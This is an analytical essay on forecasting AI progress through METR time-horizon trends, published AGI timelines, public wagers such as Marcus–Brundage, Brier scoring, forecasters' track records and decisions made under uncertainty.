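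I would estimate when AI could pass the frontier in each field from how quickly people can check new results there, rather than by adding a fixed delay to the date for mathematics. Results in theoretical computer science can be checked nearly as quickly as those in mathematics. Clinical trials are a good check on new drugs, but they take years, so even if a model proposed the right drug tomorrow, trials couldn't confirm it by 2028.

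### What drives the published forecasts

Published forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because they are about different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris, November 2026 | AI companies build superintelligence | One in three within a year |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI is better than people at essentially everything | Within a few years, if the exponential continues |
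| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The shortest forecasts depend on research feedback. Rodriguez reports that METR's study of Anthropic led Shlegeris to his estimate, and that Ryan Greenblatt calls the study a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Another year of the present trend, with a doubling every 3.6 months, would take METR's horizon to about ten working weeks, which is far short of superintelligence. Shlegeris's forecast therefore depends on progress continuing to accelerate. Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found persuasive.

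Naam criticises forecasts of this kind, including influential ones in which AI can, by 2027, do tasks that take people years. He notes that recent updates from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, still project a singularity fairly soon. To grow from 40 hours to two work-years (4,000 hours) by the end of 2027, the horizon would have to double about every 2.3 months, much faster than METR has measured over any period. Lifland and colleagues, who write those updates, set an even harder final milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. Their dates depend mainly on how much AI speeds up research and how far benchmark progress carries over to other work.

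Amodei's forecast depends on the trend covering essentially everything people do, which METR's judgment tasks give some reason to doubt.

OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher is a goal, which it may miss. Extending METR's trend from Astra to March 2028 gives a horizon of about 1,280 hours, or nearly eight work-months, so the goal looks realistic judging by benchmarks. Extending the trend in OpenAI's own research tasks gives only 23 to 72 hours. That might be enough to run experiments under direction, but hardly enough to run a research programme. OpenAI reported in November that people were still central to its research, and said its reports shouldn't be taken as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

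Metaculus forecasters put four years between the "weakly general" system and the general one, which shows how much a definition can matter. The harder question requires the system to physically assemble a model car from instructions, so slow progress in robotics could delay that date until long after AI had passed the frontier in most sciences.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, also uses a demanding definition. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

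Nobody who expects AGI in 2050 can also believe both that METR's trend will continue until then and that it measures progress towards AGI. Even at seven months per doubling, the horizon would double about 40 more times by 2050, reaching some 20 billion work-years. These experts must expect the trend to end or think that the last few human abilities have little to do with it, and either view is defensible. But their date deserves less weight now than it did in the spring, because they answered before people had absorbed OpenAI's unit distance result and well before the Riemann proof, and because the Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

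Genewein and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, decline to give a date. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, slightly less than 80,000 Hours' figure. If that continued to the end of the decade, it would be about a thousand times today's level. They don't know whether capability would grow in proportion to compute or only by a fixed amount each year, and they think progress could equally well reach the limits of present methods by then. They also warn that a median date may not be much use for making decisions when the uncertainty is this large.

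Their estimates suggest that AI could go further past the frontier even if models stopped improving. They expect the computing cost of a given AI job to fall at least fourfold a year, through cheaper hardware and more efficient methods. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Mathematicians everywhere could run searches that only the richest companies can afford now, and the number of solved problems would keep growing.

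AI routinely producing new results in fields like AI research is the one milestone that is both still ahead and specific enough to date. Extrapolating the two trends in OpenAI's data puts it in August 2029 or November 2030. Reaching it by either date would require growth to continue for another three to four years. Gott's formula gives a 63 to 71% chance of that if the trend began in 2019 and a 39 to 48% chance if it began in 2024. Shortages of money, chips and power could slow growth from 2028, while AI's help with AI research could speed it up. A roughly even chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2030 seems reasonable, with a lower chance for fields where checking a result takes years.

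## Placing the bet and scoring it

A forecast can be scored only if it states what will be measured, by what date, which results count as success, and how likely success is. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, came fairly close to this standard in a September 2025 essay, in which he accused people of misunderstanding exponential growth again. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, quotes Schrittwieser's forecast that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026.

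He gave a date and a length of time but no success rate. He was right at 50% success on METR's tasks, since METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March, but wrong at 80%, where the horizon was still about three hours in September. He also forecast that a model would match human experts in many industries by the end of 2026, and that models would often outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027. Those forecasts will be harder to score because people can disagree about what counts as "many".

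### A bet for the end of 2027

One falsifiable version of the bet is that *by 31 December 2027, METR will have measured a 50% time horizon at least ten times as long as GPT-6 Astra's, on the same tasks.* OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, which leaves 484 days for the tenfold growth.

| If the horizon doubles every | Growth by the deadline | The bet |
|---|---|---|
| 110 days (METR's latest pace) | × 21 | wins |
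| 146 days | × 10 | just wins |
| 197 days (METR's pace since 2019) | × 5.5 | loses |
| 365 days | × 2.5 | loses |

The threshold separates growth at the present pace from a return to the older, slower pace. A plateau would fall on the same side of the threshold as slower growth, so anyone who expects a plateau would need a second bet that the horizon won't double.

The wrong side could also win because of errors in METR's measurements. If those errors are as large as METR reports, the bet has about a 7% chance of losing even if the horizon really grows 21-fold, and about a 12% chance of winning if it grows only 5.5-fold.

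If the trend stays straight, the range worked out earlier implies about a 79% chance of tenfold growth by the deadline. Allowing for a 15% chance that the trend breaks first lowers this to about 67%.

The bet also needs rules for what happens if the test changes:

1. If METR changes its tasks, use the newest set on which it has measured both Astra and the later model.
2. If the tasks saturate and METR can give only a minimum horizon, a minimum of at least ten times Astra's wins. Otherwise the Epoch Capabilities Index decides, with a threshold of 181. Astra scored 167, and 14 more points correspond to roughly tenfold growth.
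3. Attempts in which a model cheats count as failures, for Astra too.
4. If a law or an agreement between developers stops frontier training for more than three months, the bet is void.

Forecasters have needed rules like these before. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion. The median forecaster gave this a 40% chance, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so nobody could score the answers. Another question, about AI companies' revenue, gave forecasters a starting figure that was several months out of date.

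The last rule matters because the AI Futures Project now forecasts on the condition that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Such a forecast is reasonable, but people could blame any miss on a slowdown unless the forecasters specify what counts as one.

### The Brier score

Suppose one forecaster gives the bet a 78% chance and another gives it 40%. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$:

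$$B = (p-o)^2$$

Here $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

| Outcome | Forecaster at 78% | Forecaster at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| At least tenfold growth | 0.048 | 0.360 |
| Less than tenfold growth | 0.608 | 0.160 |

Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 whether the bet wins or loses. The first forecaster scores much better than that after a win and much worse after a loss, because squaring the error makes confident mistakes count heavily.

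If the true chance is $q$, a forecaster who says $p$ can expect a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they really believe. The first forecaster has the better expected score whenever $q$ is above 59%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

A single result is only weak evidence about who is the better forecaster, and nowhere near enough to dismiss either of them. Tenfold growth is about twice as likely if the first forecaster is right (0.78 against 0.40), and slower growth is 2.7 times as likely if the second is right (0.60 against 0.22). If you trusted them equally beforehand, you would favour the first by about two to one after tenfold growth, or the second by nearly three to one after slower growth.

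They could also bet money at any price between their two probabilities. If a contract pays $1 for tenfold growth and costs 60 cents, the first expects to gain 18 cents by buying it and the second expects to gain 20 cents by selling it.

### Public wagers

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, describes the best-known public bet on AI progress. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bets that AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. The loser gives money to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does.

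At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even on average. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave him a 17% chance. But the stakes are weaker evidence of his confidence than they seem, because both men have pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins, and the result affects only the choice of charity.

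Much of the bet's design is good. A panel of judges decides whether each task is feasible at modest cost, which the two men suggest could mean $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task therefore doesn't fail just because nobody built a system for it. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the two men also clarified and softened the task of translating proofs into a form a computer can check. It now covers only proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics. An AI passes if it succeeds on 20 papers out of 20.

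The bet is a poor test of the trend, though, because METR's time horizon could easily grow tenfold and Brundage could still lose. He can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of the three that depend on the judges' opinion of quality: books worthy of a Pulitzer, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel. The Riemann proof might have helped him, but a mathematician steered the search for six weeks, which is hard to call "little or no human involvement".

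Marcus had offered a similar bet in 2022. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) recount that Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched his stake and that other experts soon joined in. Four of its five tasks reappear in the later bet, including writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and translating proofs. Marcus and Brundage dropped the fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they excluded physical work. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030. The difference between that forecast and Brundage's 17% shows how much a threshold and a deadline can matter.

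A smaller bet is on whether the AI market will crash by the end of 2026. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt gives a crash about a 25% chance and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) about 4%. One of their criteria for a crash is annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Remmelt will almost certainly lose, but the loss will be weak evidence about his judgment. He also thought a crash unlikely, and no crash is only 1.3 times as likely under Marcus's estimate as under Remmelt's.

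Taylor lists two longer bets on mathematics. Tamay Besiroglu bet Litt that within five years AI would produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. The Riemann proof makes the required quality look likely, so the price limit may decide that bet. In the other, simpler bet, Michael Druggan pays $1,000 if Litt says at the end of 2030 that AI has produced no interesting mathematical research, and receives $1,000 if Litt says it has.

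### How forecasts of continued growth have done

The 2025 survey is a good place to start, because it recorded everyone's answers before the results were known. These are the median forecasts:

| Measure | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
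| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were unusually bullish, as half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. But they overestimated only one of the five benchmark results, and their revenue forecast was barely half the actual figure. Those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, which suggests that long-range beliefs had little to do with skill at forecasting one year ahead.

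Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey. In her own review, she finds that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue. Her January 2026 forecasts for the end of this year include a median time horizon of 24 hours, an ECI of 169 and combined revenue of $110 billion a year for the same three companies. The ECI and revenue forecasts look close, as Astra reached an ECI of 167 in September and frontier AI was bringing in around $100 billion a year.

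Cotra's forecast of 24 hours now looks too low, since METR's November figure for Astra, about 40 hours, matches her 80th percentile. In March, after joining METR, she replaced the forecast with a guess of over 100 hours by December. She had noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

So far, the January forecast of 24 hours is closer than the March revision to 100 hours. The first is about 0.7 doublings below Astra's figure, and the second is 1.3 doublings above it. But METR's trend would reach about 85 hours by the end of December, so the March forecast could still turn out better if METR measures a stronger model before then. She also doubted that METR could build tasks to measure such lengths.

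Cotra also listed things she was about 80% sure AI still couldn't do by December. One was writing, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. That prediction looks wrong after OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem in May.

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions, and its own authors have graded them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. Its prediction for OpenAI's revenue was closer, at $18 billion a year compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion.

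In August they raised the grade to 70–90%. Part of that rise may have come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss. They were open about the change, but a bet should fix the list of predictions at the start.

The score for time horizons depends on which forecast you use. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. The fairer score is 0.66, because someone who bet on the published curve would have lost.

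Even the corrected model is about to miss its prediction of an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, Astra's is between 7 and 10 hours. One more doubling before January would still leave it six to nine times shorter than predicted. A curve that gets steeper with time can match the data well one year and be far off the next, so the earlier grade of 1.04 was weak support for the model.

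The assessment of the scenario's forecast for how much AI would speed up research has moved the other way. In August it was the category furthest behind schedule. By 10 November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues judged AI's contribution to be five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can't have changed that much in three months, so the swing must be mostly because the speed-up is hard to measure.

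Their forecasts of later milestones have also moved in both directions. The predicted dates moved later during 2025, and then *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising a forecast is good practice, but when it changes every quarter, each version needs its own score so that the last one doesn't get all the credit.

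Kokotajlo also has an older record, a 2021 forecast of AI's next five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly all of it right. Two of the exceptions were events that happened earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. Naam thinks forecasts based on METR's chart badly misjudge real work, but he calls many of the forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate".

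Forecasts that AI would soon match people in general ability have done much worse. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. The sceptic Marcus offered to bet against him, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Taylor grades Musk's forecast mostly false. She also grades as false Dario Amodei's 2025 claim that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months.

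A similar claim can be scored soon. Anthropic has said it expects AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined this precisely enough to test and gave it about a 6% chance.

Some cautious forecasts have already proved too slow. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt expected METR's horizon to double about every 170 days and reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. At METR's latest pace, the horizon would grow from Astra's one week to two weeks around the end of 2026.

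### How forecasts of a slowdown have done

People have claimed at least three times that AI progress was stalling. Marcus argued in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and GPT-4 appeared a year later. In November 2024, news reports described shrinking gains from larger training runs. The following month, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from about 2% to about 24%. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, commentators again suggested that progress was levelling off. The longest time horizon METR has measured has since grown roughly elevenfold, though the tasks have changed.

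These announcements were partly right. OpenAI's perplexity data suggest that its base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as the 2024 reports implied. The mistake was to assume that AI as a whole would slow down too. Marcus's 2022 argument was largely about reliability and understanding, questions that a longer time horizon doesn't settle.

Most such claims are also hard to score. In February 2025, Fortune published an article by Gary Marcus headlined "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". The headline was true, but it described the past and contained no prediction. The Wharton S-curve is a rare exception because it implied a ceiling that could be tested against new models, which exceeded it.

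Marcus's forecasts of what AI still won't be able to do by a specific, near-term date have been much better than predictions of an imminent wall. He predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the Brundage tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor marks this correct. He would also have won his bet against Musk.

Metaculus forecasts provide some support for the slower view. In late 2024, the median date for the first general AI system was around 2031. In July 2026, it was October 2032, so after a year and a half of rapid benchmark progress, forecasters still expected to wait almost as long as before. But nobody can score either date yet, and the question requires robotics as well as intelligence.

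A better way to test people with long timelines is to ask them about next year too. The Forecasting Research Institute does this by asking a panel whose median date for AGI is 2050 to forecast near-term progress on METR's time horizon. If the panelists have long timelines because they expect benchmark progress to slow, their near-term forecasts should soon start to prove right or wrong. But if they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, they could forecast the time horizon well and still be wrong about 2050, or the reverse.

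### One run of history

People who extended a measured trend by a year have done better overall than people who predicted that progress would soon stall or that superintelligence was imminent. But these forecasts are far from independent, because nearly all of them cover the same few years, when spending rose quickly and reasoning models arrived. If spending had collapsed in 2025, most of the successful forecasts would have failed together. Twenty correct forecasts about those years may provide little more evidence than two or three independent ones, and none of them covers a year in which developers ran short of money or chips.

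People also choose which predictions to publicise. Taylor calls her list a convenience sample and warns that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect impressive AI. This could explain why most of the predictions she graded were too optimistic, while the survey's medians were not. Sceptics can also be selective, by remembering their opponents' failed forecasts. Surveys provide the fairest records because they collect everyone's answers in advance.

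Publishing the old forecast beside the new one also helps, because readers can then score both. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, and acknowledges that such guesses are unstable.

### Acting on a forecast you doubt

You don't have to think continued growth is likely to prepare for it. Suppose preparing costs $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$ that you'd suffer only if growth continued. If you prepare, you pay $C$ whatever happens. If you don't, you lose $pL$ on average, where $p$ is the chance of continued growth. You should therefore prepare when

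$$pL > C$$

Suppose a company could spend $1 million on better security to prevent a $10 million loss from attacks by much stronger AI. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 10%, so the forecaster at 78% and the one at 40% should both spend the money. Their disagreement would affect the decision only if preparing cost between 40% and 78% of the loss.

The rule assumes that preparing would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, the break-even chance doubles to 20%. The rule also assumes that the company has to decide now. If the company could install the same protection in a month, it might do better to wait for METR's next measurement.

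A plateau can be the more dangerous outcome for someone who has borrowed to build. A developer might put $1 billion of its own money and $4 billion of debt into a data centre. If demand keeps growing, it makes $500 million. If demand stalls and the data centre loses 20% of its value, it loses its entire $1 billion. Had it paid for everything itself, it would have lost the same $1 billion but still owned a data centre worth $4 billion.

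Going by average profit, the developer should build if $p$ is above two thirds:

$$0.5\,p > 1-p$$

The forecaster at 78% would go ahead, with an expected profit of $170 million. But a developer that risked everything on three such projects in a row, each with an independent 78% chance of success, would have only a 47% chance of surviving all three. The developer could also default on the loan and go bankrupt while growth continued, if demand arrived two years late.

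Such a developer should borrow less, build in stages or sign up customers first, even if it thinks growth will probably continue. Zvi applies a similar test to plans for dealing with superintelligence. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it assumes a 2027 arrival and has no fallback for a later one.
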